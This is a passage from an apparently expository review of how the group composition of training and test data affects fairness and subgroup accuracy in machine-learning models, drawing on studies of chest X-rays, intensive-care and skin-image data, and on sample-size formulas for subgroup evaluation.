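Suppose a group that makes up 10 percent of the population has twice as much label noise as everyone else. Equalizing the two groups' errors then requires four times as many records from the small group as from the rest. In a sample of 2,000, that means 1,600 records from the small group and 400 from everyone else, which gives the small group a PPR of 8. A proportional sample would have 200 and 1,800. If everyone else's noise is 1, the gap in error is 0.094 for the proportional sample and 0.025 for an equal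 split of 1,000 each, so the equal split removes nearly three-quarters of the gap.

The best allocation depends heavily on the goal. If the developer instead wanted the lowest average error across the population, Rolf's formula applied to the same errors would give the small group about 540 records. Equal error across groups may be impossible, because a group with five times the noise would need 25 times as many records and may not have that many members.

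The theorem is a better guide to which group needs more records than to exactly how many. It leaves out the mistakes that noise makes inevitable, which would be more common in the noisier group even with perfect thresholds and unlimited records. It also treats the distance between the estimated and true thresholds as an error rate. Near the true threshold, a person is almost equally likely to have either label, so a small misplacement causes few extra mistakes, and their number grows roughly with the square of the distance. On that basis, a group with twice the noise needs about twice as many records (roughly 1,333 to 667) rather than four times as many.

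### Varying the shares in real data

Borza and colleagues then ran experiments on six datasets. Four were the ones on which they had tested their recruitment algorithm, covering law students, borrowers, intensive-care patients and Texas employees. The other two were the Adult Income census data and a dataset on crime in American communities. For the first four, they drew training samples of 2,000 records and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent in small steps. They fitted logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees, and compared the models' AUC for the two groups.

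In the intensive-care data, the models predicted whether patients would recover. When Borza and colleagues used stratified sampling from all the available records, raising a group's share improved its AUC or at least did not lower it. But changing the shares could make the two groups' AUCs equal only when patients were grouped by age. When they were grouped by ethnicity or gender, the same group had the higher AUC whatever its share.

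In the Adult Income data, a racial, age or gender group's share hardly affected the results unless it was near 0 or 100 percent. This fits the scaling law for the same census data, in which doubling the number of women cut the first part of the loss for women by only 1 percent.

Making the model more complex did more to narrow the gaps between groups. Borza and colleagues varied the depth of each tree from 1 to 8 and the number of trees from 1 to 500. Larger models generally had smaller gaps in AUC, sensitivity and specificity, plausibly because more complex models can fit each group's patterns with less compromise. Overall accuracy also tended to improve, though it fell somewhat for the very largest models. In a couple of cases from the law-school and crime data, the extra complexity made no significant difference. But it costs much less than recruiting people, so a developer might reasonably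 try it first.

### The same shares from different hospitals

The results changed when Borza and colleagues got the same shares by choosing hospitals instead of individual patients. For ethnicity and gender, raising one group's share of the training data above its share of the test data then made predictions worse for every group, including that one.

Choosing whole hospitals changes more than the demographic mix. If a group makes up 60 percent of the patients at one hospital and 20 percent at another, a developer can reach 60 percent only by drawing every patient from the first. The dataset then reflects that hospital's mix of illnesses, treatments and record-keeping, and loses everything the second hospital could have added. Stratified sampling from the pooled records avoids most of this because each group's records still come from many hospitals. Borza and colleagues got similar results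 with their own selection algorithm and with one that had full information about the hospitals, so they blame the use of whole hospitals rather than the method of choosing them.

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, found much the same in a larger set of comparisons. For each of 12 hospitals in an American intensive-care database, they trained a model on 1,000 of the hospital's patients. They then added up to 1,000 patients from another hospital, either a cross-section or only members of one ethnic group. Neither the increase in a group's share nor the number of records added from that group reliably predicted whether the model became more accurate for that group. Choosing hospitals with patients similar to the target hospital's did not reliably help either. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy for White and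 Black patients but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

The study could easily have missed modest benefits. Each test set had 400 patients, so a group that made up a tenth of them would have about 40. If the model were right for 90 percent of that group, the standard error of its accuracy would be nearly 5 percentage points on a single test set. Still, a developer who picks the hospital with the most patients from a scarce group shouldn't count on an improvement. Tan and colleagues suspect that differences in how often the outcome occurs are part of the problem, and they got the best results by combining new data with a correction to the model's predicted probabilities.

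### Drawing from the worst-performing group

If the right shares are hard to calculate in advance, a developer can let the model's mistakes determine them. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a simple loop:

1. Measure the current model's loss for each group on a separate set of records.
2. Draw a new record from the group with the highest loss.
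3. Update the model with that record and return to step 1.

The aim is min-max fairness, which means making the highest loss of any group as low as possible. Making predictions worse for the better-served groups can help satisfy a rule that demands equal results, but it does not help achieve min-max fairness. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the loop approaches this goal for convex losses, which include those of linear and logistic regression. After T updates, part of the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The rest depends on how many records from the smallest group are available in step 1, and more updates do not reduce it.

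They tested the method by predicting hospital readmissions from 101,766 records of people with diabetes. It lowered the error for the two oldest age groups compared with ordinary training. On two datasets of fewer than 2,000 records each, the worst-off group's loss fell while the other groups' losses typically rose.

The method can waste a budget because it considers how badly a group is doing and ignores how much another record would help. Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets*, show this with simulated genetic data. They trained separate models to predict a disease in people of European and African descent, and measured performance by the average benefit per person of treating those at high risk. With 500 training samples, the benefit was 0.16 for the European group and 1.69 for the African group. With 5,000, it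 was 0.45 and 2.31. The European group was always worse off, so a rule that draws from the worst-performing group spent the entire budget on it. The African group would have gained about twice as much from the same samples. (Cai and colleagues chose the settings that produced this pattern, and real genetic scores tend to do worse in people of African descent.)

Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that a hard group can dominate the sampling, so they draw some records from the whole population and only the rest from the worst-off group. Cai and colleagues instead use the last few batches to estimate how much each group's performance improves per dollar, then buy the next batch where the weighted improvement is largest. The developer sets the weights and can give more weight to a group that past research neglected. Cai and colleagues prove that this method finds the best allocation if returns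 diminish and one group's records do not affect how much another group's records help.

Maximising a weighted total can leave some groups with no training data. In an invented example, Cai and colleagues divide a budget for labelling satellite images among four countries. The best allocation for average performance takes 500 images from each of two countries and none from the others. Average performance rises from 18.8 with equal numbers to 21.4, but it is 25.5 in the two sampled countries and 17.3 in the other two. The 17.3 depends on the assumption that a foreign image is worth 60 percent of a local one in one of the unsampled countries and 30 percent in the other, which a developer with no images from those countries could not check.

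Other weaknesses affect any method that relies on measured errors. If the labels are biased, lowering the measured loss makes the model reproduce the bias more closely. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested resampling and worst-group training on four datasets and found that the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined the groups. The worst-performing group also need not be a minority. Borza and colleagues found that sampling for fairness often over-sampled the majority.

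*Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification* (2021) addresses a different problem, the difficulty of measuring a model's error precisely for a group with few records. It borrows the principle of "optimism" from the theory of multi-armed bandit problems, which favours options that little is known about. Abernethy and colleagues object that the paper's proof relies on assumptions that often fail in practice.

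### Many splits do about equally well

In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) support Rolf's finding that average results often change little across a wide range of splits. They trained models on 343 mixes of four groups in each of four datasets. In one dataset, the model had to tell waterbirds from land birds against backgrounds of water or land, so the groups were the four combinations of bird and background. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy across the groups, with equal weight for each.

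Equal balance gave 95.3 percent on the bird images, and the best tenth of the mixes gave between 95.9 and 96.6 percent. Some of that advantage is luck, because Pan and colleagues trained each mix once and picked the best from 343 candidates. When they repeated the training three times for the top mixes, their averages ranged from 95.4 to 96.5 percent. Many unequal mixes were about as good as equal balance, and a few were perhaps a point better. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) also argues that the best allocation need not be balanced, and tries to predict from a model's internal representations when the split will matter.

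Pan and colleagues use the flatness to save data. They estimate how easily the model can recognise the bird and the background, then calculate which change in the mix would raise accuracy fastest. This takes far less computing than Rolf's method, which requires training many models. On one dataset, the bird images, their method reached 84.2 percent accuracy for the worst-off group, against 79.4 percent for a version of Rolf's scaling law. In most of their other tests, it improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal balance.

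Another of their experiments shows the limits of balancing without new data. They started with 9,000 bird images in four groups, one with 28 images and the largest with 6,404. They copied images until every group had 6,404, which meant using each of the 28 about 229 times. The lowest accuracy for any group was then 36.6 percent, slightly below the 37.6 percent without copying. An uneven target, with 857 images for the group that started with 28, raised the lowest accuracy to 54.1 percent.

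Pan and colleagues warn that people could misuse their results to justify neglecting minorities. The experiments would not support that, because all 343 mixes included every group, and the smallest share was about 1.6 percent.

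## Why does adding data from a group sometimes change nothing?

*Representation Invariance and Allocation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also tested mixes that left a group out, which Pan and colleagues did not. The researchers first trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, with every group present. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on further data) using 11 equal-sized datasets in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points. They did nine runs at each share and fitted a straight line to the group's accuracy.

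The table gives the slopes of those lines when the whole model was retrained, averaged over the two groups in each pair. A slope of 5 means that a group's accuracy rose by an average of 5 percentage points as its share of the data went from 0% to 100%.

| Data and task | Most sensitive grouping | Other groupings | Random halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), fluid around the lungs | Frontal or side view, 3.4 | Age 0.9, sex 0.4, race −0.3 | 0.0 |
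| Skin images (HAM10000), malignant lesions | Source of the image, 12.9 | Place on the body 8.2, sex 5.8, age 4.9 | −1.0 |
| Online comments (Civil Comments), toxicity | Mentions of sexual orientation, 9.4 | Mentions of race 3.7, religion 3.1, gender 2.3 | 0.8 |

The model was about as accurate on X-rays of people over 60 when all the fine-tuning images came from that group as when none did. For the skin images, the source made a large difference. Random halves should have a slope of zero, so a slope of about one point in the skin or comment data is probably noise.

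Each image added from the group replaced one from the other group, so the slope is near zero if both kinds of image help the group about equally. The added images may still have been useful. In Rolf's scaling law, such a group would benefit from the total number of records but gain little extra from records of its own.

The models had also seen every group before fine-tuning began. When Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss changed about ten times as steeply with a group's share of the data as when they retrained only the final layer. A developer training from scratch therefore has more reason to worry about shares than the table suggests.

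### Three explanations that work only sometimes

One might expect extra data to help a group most if the group was rare in the original training data, if the model initially did badly on it, or if one label was much more common than the other among its records. Alloula and colleagues checked how well each of these predicted the slopes.

Rarity was not significantly correlated with the slope in any of the three datasets. Low starting accuracy predicted the slope better than the paper's summary implies. Groups with lower starting accuracy gained more in the comments (a correlation of 0.93) and the X-rays (0.52), but the correlation was only 0.06 for the skin images. Label imbalance was strongly correlated with the slope only in the comments. A developer could not have known in advance whether starting accuracy would be a useful guide for their dataset.

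Alloula and colleagues also tried to fit Rolf's scaling law to the X-ray data, and their estimates were unstable too. One fitted constant was about 3,137, with a standard deviation of 13,746.

### The latent separation hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and its final layer makes the prediction from those numbers. Alloula and colleagues propose that a group's share of the data matters when the model represents that group differently from others, even among cases with the same label. They call this the latent separation hypothesis, where "latent" refers to the network's internal representations.

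In one experiment, a network had to say whether handwritten digits, coloured red or green, were even or odd. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so the network can represent a red 3 and a green 3 in nearly the same way, and whatever it learns from one applies to the other. But it recognises a 2 and an 8 from different shapes, so learning low digits helps it little with high ones. As expected, accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply as their share of the training data fell, while the share of each colour made almost no difference.

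Part of the hypothesis has a proof. Let Z be the representation, Y the true label (0 or 1) and A the group (0 or 1). The theorem supposes that the two groups' representations are close for each label y:

TVD(P(Z | Y = y, A = 1), P(Z | Y = y, A = 0)) ≤ ε

TVD is the total variation distance, used earlier to compare a dataset with a population. Now take two models with the same representation but different final layers. If Acc₁ and Acc₂ are their overall accuracies, and Acc₁(a) and Acc₂(a) their accuracies for group a, then:

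|Acc₁(a) − Acc₂(a)| ≤ 2ε + |Acc₁ − Acc₂|

Accuracy here is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Among cases with the same label, the proportion a model gets right in one group can differ from the proportion it gets right overall by at most ε. Two models' accuracies in a group can therefore differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies. (The main text has 4ε, but the proof in the appendix establishes 2ε.) If ε is 0.02 and the models are equally accurate overall, changing the groups' shares can move a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

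The theorem assumes that fine-tuning changes only the final layer and leaves the representation fixed. It also assumes that the two fine-tuning datasets differ only in the groups' shares, with the same proportion of each label overall and within each group, and that both models are tested on the same data. The argument actually works for any two final layers, regardless of how they were trained. It proves that shares matter little when separation is small, but not that they matter a lot when separation is large. The evidence for the latter is experimental.

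### Measuring separation

To measure separation, Alloula and colleagues did the following:

1. Run the test cases through the model and record the numbers that reach its final layer, 1,024 of them in the X-ray model.
2. Compress these into fewer dimensions by principal component analysis, keeping at least 70 percent of the variation.
3. For each label and each dimension, sort each group's values into 50 bins and calculate the total variation distance between the two groups.
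4. Average the distances.

This measure treats each dimension separately, but the theorem concerns all the dimensions together. Two groups can match on every dimension and still differ in how the dimensions combine, just as two datasets can have the same marginal proportions but different joint proportions. The measured distance can then be too small for the theorem's guarantee to hold. Small samples can make the measured distance too large. The skin test set had only 1,000 images, 175 of them malignant, and even random halves of it had a measured separation above 0.25. At that level the theorem allows accuracy to change by more than 50 points, which is too wide a range to be useful.

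Another approach is to train a program to predict group membership from the representations. If the groups are the same size, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TVD)/2, so a TVD of 0.17 corresponds to 58.5 percent. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology*, trained such programs on tissue slides from 257,322 patients. The AUC for recognising a patient's sex was 0.970 from stomach tissue and 0.594 from pancreatic tissue. If the hypothesis is right, the share of women in the training data may matter more for a model of stomach tissue than for one of pancreatic tissue. The study did not test this prediction, because it did not vary the shares of women and men in a diagnostic model's training data.

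### How well separation predicts the effect of shares

In all three real datasets, the separation between groups was significantly correlated with the model's sensitivity to their shares of the training data. This held both when Alloula and colleagues retrained only the final layer and when they retrained the whole model. Features of the image, such as the X-ray view, usually separated groups more than demographic characteristics did.

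The skin result is the weakest because it rests on only five groupings, and one of them fits badly. Lesions on the limbs and lesions on the trunk were no more separated than random halves, yet changing their shares shifted accuracy by 8.2 points when the whole model could be retrained. The theorem doesn't cover retraining the whole model, but a developer who relied on separation would have missed the second most important grouping in the dataset.

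A correlation also does not show whether separation causes the sensitivity. Alloula and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty during the original X-ray training that pushed the representations of frontal and side views together. Across five groupings, average separation fell from 0.995 to 0.87, and the average effect of shares on accuracy fell from 1.0 point to zero. This supports the hypothesis, but overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4 to 73.7 percent, and a model that has learned less from its data may respond less to any change in the data. A separation of 0.87 is also still high enough that the theorem would allow almost any change in accuracy.

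The most practical test used two radiology models that had each learned from over a million images. CheXagent was trained on images and text, and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2 on images alone. Alloula and colleagues used both models to turn MIMIC-CXR images into representations, then measured how separate the groups were before training a final layer on data with different group shares. In both models, view and scanner type separated the images most, followed by age, then sex and ethnicity. The hypothesis therefore implied that developers should balance views and scanners first.

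The prediction was right, with correlations between separation and sensitivity ranging from 0.60 to 0.95. Compared with training on one kind of image alone, an even split of views or scanner types raised average accuracy across the groups by more than 2 points with CheXagent and more than 3 with the other model. Splitting evenly by sex or race made little difference. Because the comparison was with training data that had none of a group, it doesn't show that the split has to be even.

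A developer can make this check before paying for new data, using only an existing model and a few group labels. The check can't determine the best share for each group, and Alloula and colleagues doubt that anyone could calculate those shares reliably. They also warn that their groups were coarse. Even if the share of White patients makes no difference when all other patients are grouped together, the shares of particular ethnic groups could still matter.

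### Images of women

Two earlier studies are often cited as evidence that training on more images of women may not help women. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) trained models to find diseases in chest X-rays from two collections, NIH and CheXpert. They took 0, 50 or 100 percent of the training images from women, keeping the total fixed and using one image per patient. They always tested the models on equal numbers of women and men.

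For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the NIH models did better on men whatever the proportion of women in the training images, even when all the images were of women. In CheXpert, the models did better on women. Removing the lower two-fifths of every image did not close the gap, which is evidence against some researchers' suggestion that breast tissue causes it by obscuring the lungs. A purely anatomical cause also should not favor men in one collection and women in another.

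The test data seems a more likely cause. When Weng and colleagues trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps between the sexes appeared only in tests on NIH, wherever the training images came from. Software extracted the labels in both collections from doctors' reports, and Weng and colleagues found signs of frequent labeling errors, particularly in NIH. Adding training images of women would not correct wrong labels in the test set.

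These results measure the gap between women and men, which can persist even if performance changes for both groups. Weng and colleagues report that the share of women did affect performance, strongly for some diseases. Their study is good evidence that balancing the data may not make performance equal, but much weaker evidence that the share of women makes no difference.

Čevora, Glocker and Bai (2024), in *Quantifying the Impact of Population Shift Across Age and Sex*, trained programs to outline organs in abdominal CT scans, using only men or only women, with equal numbers of scans. They scored the programs by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume shared by the program's outline and an expert's, divided by the sum of the two volumes. In the AMOS dataset, the program trained on men scored 1.25 percent higher on women's left kidneys than the program trained on women did.

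In the other dataset, TotalSegmentator, men's kidneys scored about 6 percent worse when the program had trained only on women. But women's left kidneys scored 2.5 percent better when it had trained on men. Averaging the two effects, as Alloula's slopes do, makes a group's own data appear to help by only about 2 percent and hides the substantial loss for men.

Čevora and colleagues think the explanation is variety. The volumes of men's kidneys in TotalSegmentator had a standard deviation of 80 millilitres, against 69 for women's, so the scans of men may have given the program a wider range of examples. Greater variety in organ volume also tended to accompany better results elsewhere in that dataset, though less clearly in AMOS. The evidence is weak, but it is consistent with the argument for coverage, which is that a program needs examples of the full range of kidneys and that a patient's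 sex is only a rough guide to that range.

### When rebalancing helps the worst-off group

Other studies have found that simple rebalancing works well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested it on four standard datasets by discarding records at random until every group was the same size as the smallest. Averaged across the datasets, accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 73.5 to 78.8 percent. The best specialised method reached 80.5 percent but took about seven times as long to train.

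In a set of bird images like those Pan and colleagues used, the smallest of the four combinations of bird and background had 56 images. Balancing the groups meant cutting each to 56, which left 224 of the 4,795 training images, yet the lowest accuracy of any group rose from 85.5 to 89.1 percent. The improvement did not come from fixing a shortage of images, because the smallest group received no new ones.

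The explanation is a spurious correlation, a link between a label and an irrelevant feature that holds in the training data but not in general. Most waterbirds in the photographs were over water, so a model could do well by using the background, but it then failed on waterbirds over land. Discarding images until each type of bird appeared equally often on each background meant that the background no longer predicted the bird. Idrissi and colleagues therefore defined their groups by label and attribute together, such as waterbirds over land, whereas Alloula and colleagues changed the shares of whole groups, such as all images with a side view.

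Another of the four datasets contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognise blond hair. In the training data, 24.2 percent of the women and 2.0 percent of the men are blond, and men make up 42 percent of the photographs. Adding men at random until they made up 50 percent would give both sexes a PPR of 1 relative to a half-male population. But still only 2 percent of the men would be blond, so the rule "man, therefore not blond" would work as well as before.

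To break the link, a developer can give each record this weight:

w(y, z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y, z)

Here y is the label, z is the attribute, and P is the proportion of the training data. A blond man gets a weight of about 7.3 and a blond woman about 0.62. Hair colour and sex are then unrelated in the weighted data, although men still make up 42 percent of the total weight. Weighting can therefore remove the shortcut without changing the PPR. Correcting the PPR can also leave the shortcut in place.

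*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the distinction on a larger scale, comparing 20 training methods on 12 datasets and classifying each dataset by its main problem. The table shows how balancing changed accuracy for the worst-off group, compared with ordinary training.

| Main problem | Balancing the final layer | Balancing the earlier layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
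| One label much rarer | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| One attribute much rarer | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| An attribute missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Resampling helped in one chest X-ray dataset but not in another. In CheXpert, where one label was rare, it raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 41.7 to 74.3 percent. In MIMIC-CXR, where the main problem was a rare attribute, accuracy for the worst-off group fell slightly, from 68.6 to 67.5 percent.

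The 0.0 for rare attributes is evidence that balancing class labels does not fix scarcity, but not that more records from a scarce group would fail to help. Unless they state otherwise, Yang and colleagues report results for training without attribute labels, so balancing means balancing only the class labels, which leaves a rare group about as rare as before.

Studies that balance demographic groups directly have found smaller benefits. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, repeated images from smaller groups until all groups were the same size. None of the more complex methods did better for the worst-off group, but balancing beat ordinary training only in some cases. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), training on a balanced subset of real images raised the score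 for the worst-off of ten groups defined by age and sex from 0.172 to 0.204, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score fell from 0.784 to 0.728, presumably because the subset was smaller than the full dataset.

Adding 40,000 artificial images, balanced by group, to 40,000 real ones raised the worst score to about 0.31 without lowering the average. With only 500 real images, the same artificial images made the model worse.

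The balancing method also matters. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* found that repeating scarce records or giving them more weight often caused accuracy for the worst-off group to collapse, while discarding records could remove important examples from small groups. A mixture of discarding and resampling was more reliable.

### When balancing leaves a shortcut in place

Even weights that make a label and an attribute unrelated can fail to produce a fair model. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out when they succeed. Let C be the features that a model should use, such as the shape of a bird, and R everything else in the input, such as the background. Y is the label and Z the attribute. Balancing is enough if both of these hold in the original data:

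- C is independent of Z given Y. Waterbirds have the same range of shapes over land as over water.
- R is independent of Y and C given Z. Among pictures taken over water, the details of the background reveal nothing more about the bird.

They altered images of handwritten digits to show what happens when the conditions hold and when they don't. The task was to tell low digits from high ones. In the simplest version, a coloured strip was strongly associated with the answer in the training data. On test images without that association, balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 38.0 to 83.6 percent.

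They then added a green cross whose position was also associated with the answer, and balanced only the strip. The model could still use the cross, and accuracy for the worst-off group was 55.5 percent. Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, may be a real example of such a second cue. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that, in both of the X-ray collections Weng and colleagues used, models were more likely to miss a collapsed lung in patients without a drain. Balancing the data by sex and disease does not remove that cue. Drains might also be the unknown factor behind Weng's gaps, though nobody has shown that they explain the reversal.

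In another version, the strip was one colour if the digit was high or a hidden factor was present, and the other colour otherwise. Balancing the digit against the hidden factor doesn't help, because the colour still depends on the digit. If half the digits are high and the hidden factor is present half the time, a model that uses only the colour is right in 75 percent of the balanced training cases. It is wrong about every low digit with the hidden factor, and in the experiment, accuracy for the worst-off group was zero.

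Balancing can also discard useful information when the input causes the label rather than the reverse. For example, a review's wording affects whether readers find it helpful, whereas a bird's species determines its shape. Schrouff and colleagues added meaningless markers to Amazon reviews and made them correlate with the helpfulness ratings. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 9.2 to 39.9 percent, which is still below chance. Selecting reviews by rating and marker together creates an association between the marker and the wording, which were previously unrelated. A penalty that discouraged the model from using the marker worked better on the unbalanced data.

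They also balanced a sample of the celebrity photographs by sex and hair colour. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 31.4 to 67.4 percent, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9 percent. Their tests pointed to another feature linked to hair colour, but they could not identify it.

Which groups a developer balances may therefore matter more than how exactly the numbers match. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* found that balancing by some groupings gave worse results than no correction, and that the best way to make a model fairer to one set of groups was sometimes to balance a different set. If chest drains cause part of the gap between women and men, balancing the X-rays by whether they show a drain could help women more than balancing them by sex.

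## How should test data be sampled so that results hold for each group?

Developers can find out whether a model works for a group only by testing it on enough members of that group. Training data can have whatever proportions produce the best model, but test data have to measure its performance accurately. An overall score, such as sensitivity across all patients, is accurate for the target population only if the test set has the population's mix of cases or is weighted to match it. A subgroup's score does not depend on how many other people are in the test set, but the cases from that subgroup have to be typical of it.

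The usual solution is to sample small groups more heavily than their share of the population, report a result for each group, and weight these results to get the overall result. Suppose a disease affects 10 percent of people in every group. A model detects 80 percent of cases in a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, and 90 percent in everyone else. The table compares two test sets of 10,000 people.

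| Test set | People from small group | Of whom have the disease | Small group's sensitivity | Overall sensitivity, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 500 | 50 | 80% ± 11 points | 89.5% ± 1.9 points |
| Oversampled | 2,500 | 250 | 80% ± 5 points | 89.5% ± 2.1 points |

Oversampling more than halves the small group's margin of error and barely widens the overall one. Without weights, the oversampled test set would give an overall sensitivity of 87.5 percent, because a quarter of its cases come from the small group.

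The right weights depend on the measure. For sensitivity, each group's weight is its share of the people who have the disease, and for specificity it is the group's share of those who don't. If the disease were twice as common in the small group as elsewhere, its weight for sensitivity would be 9.5 percent instead of 5 percent. An overall AUC also compares sick people in one group with healthy people in another, so developers can't calculate it by averaging the groups' AUCs. They have to calculate it from the individual records, weighted to match the population.

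### How many cases does a subgroup need?

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people in the group who have the disease. If the sensitivity is s and there are n₊ such people, the 95 percent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n₊)

In the proportional test set, the small group has 500 members but only 50 positive cases, so the margin for sensitivity is 11 points. Specificity is much easier to estimate because the other 450 members are healthy. If specificity is 90 percent, its margin is about 3 points. To reduce the sensitivity margin to 5 points, a developer needs about 246 positive cases, which requires about 2,460 members of the group. A proportional test set would need about 49,000 people to include that many.

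Even a test set of nearly that size can be too small when the disease is rare. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested a Google system on mammograms from a representative sample of 50,000 women at two London screening centres. After exclusions, 45,602 women remained, of whom 723 had cancer, including cancers found up to 39 months later. Twenty-five of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. The subgroup scanned on Siemens machines had only 35, and sensitivity in that group was 5.7 points lower with the AI than with two human readers, with an interval from 14.3 points lower to no difference. The team saw no notable differences across subgroups, but the study could have missed a serious difference in groups this small.

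Most published tests of commercial radiology AI do not report subgroup results. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, reviewed 545 studies of 252 radiology products. Only 77 studies gave both the number of patients and the product's performance in each subgroup. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup performance than older ones.

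They calculated that a study of a product that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays needs 139 women and 139 men with tuberculosis to estimate a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 points for each sex. If a tenth of patients have the disease, the study needs about 1,400 patients of each sex. By this standard, 14 of the 21 datasets they examined may be too small. The total number of patients is a poor guide, because prevalence varies so much between datasets. Fewer than 20 people had tuberculosis in a dataset of 5,887, where the prevalence was 0.3 percent, while half the people in a dataset of 140 had it. Even 139 cases of each sex would leave a margin of error of about 7 points on the difference in sensitivity between women and men.

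Walston and colleagues also worked out how low a subgroup's sensitivity could be without showing up in the overall figure. If the overall sensitivity is S, the subgroup supplies a fraction x of the positive cases, and every case the model misses belongs to that subgroup, then:

S_min = 1 − (1 − S)/x

One widely studied product had an average sensitivity of 84 percent, and women were 47 percent of patients, so sensitivity for women could have been as low as 66 percent. For a group that supplied 14 percent of the cases, it could have been zero. These figures are lower limits, not estimates, because they assume that as many of the missed cases as possible were in that one group. They also assume that a group's share of patients equals its share of positive cases, which is true only if the disease is equally common in every group.

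Researchers often use a minimum count instead of calculating a margin of error. *Tutorial*, a guide to prediction research on blood clots, advises against validating a model on fewer than 100 events (cases in which the predicted outcome occurs). With 100 events and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the margin is about 8 points. *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a study of whether fairness audits are reproducible, compared error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. With 30 positive cases and the same sensitivity, the margin is about 14 points.

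The same study shows why a pass-or-fail result should be reported with a confidence interval. It ran the same models under different numerical settings and checked whether the gap between groups still passed or failed a limit of 0.05. The result changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the confidence interval included the limit, and in none of the other 43. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found similar instability across 20 random splits of the data into training and test sets. For one small group, a fixed limit signalled unfairness in about half the splits, while a test that accounted for the group's size gave the same result in all 20.

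### Counting patients, not records

All these margins assume that the cases are independent, but medical datasets often contain many records from the same person. Petrick and colleagues point out that images from one patient are correlated, so developers should keep all of them in either the training set or the test set. Within the test set, the correlation makes the data less informative than they look. If each patient supplies m records and the correlation between two records from one patient is ρ, the design effect is:

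1 + (m − 1)ρ

A test set might have 1,000 video frames, 50 from each of 20 operations. If the correlation between frames from the same operation is 0.5, the design effect is 25.5, and the 1,000 frames give about as much information as 39 independent ones. In *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025) collected common mistakes in testing surgical AI from 92 experts. Their experiments on surgical videos showed that ignoring this kind of clustering could understate uncertainty and change which algorithm ranked first.

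The problem is worst for small groups. In one comparison by race in *Same Model, Different People*, the true-positive rates for the two groups were based on 43 and 31 hospital readmissions, which came from only 38 and 24 patients.

### Enriching a test set with disease

If developers already know who has the disease, they can also sample by disease status, for example by taking 250 people with the disease and 250 without it from the small group. This gives the same 5-point margin for sensitivity as the oversampled test set above, with 500 members of the group instead of 2,500.

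Enrichment distorts any measure that depends on how common the disease is. One such measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the model's positive results that are correct. If π is the prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

Gunzer, Jantscher and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility of artificial intelligence models in computed tomography of the head*, could compare prevalence in the data with real-world figures for 30 studies of head scans. On average, the condition was present in 50 percent of training cases, 47 percent of test cases and 22 percent of real-world cases. If a model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent, its positive results are right 90 percent of the time at a prevalence of 50 percent, 72 percent of the time at 22 percent, and less than a third of the time at 5 percent.

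Accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose one model has a sensitivity of 95 percent and a specificity of 80 percent, and another has the reverse. At a prevalence of 50 percent, both classify 87.5 percent of cases correctly. At 22 percent, the first classifies about 83 percent correctly and the second about 92 percent.

A test set doesn't seem to need the real prevalence, although Gunzer and colleagues conclude that it should have it because otherwise it may make a model look better than it is. Petrick and colleagues explain that sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same if enrichment changes only the prevalence. A developer who knows the real prevalence can then calculate the PPV from the formula, separately for each group if prevalence differs between groups.

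Enrichment often changes the kind of cases too, which is a harder problem. If the extra scans come from a specialist hospital, the bleeds in them may be larger and easier to see than those in an ordinary emergency department. The measured sensitivity will then be too high, and adjusting for prevalence won't correct it. Developers can reduce this risk by picking the extra cases at random from all the people with the disease at the hospitals where they plan to use the model.

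### Combinations of characteristics

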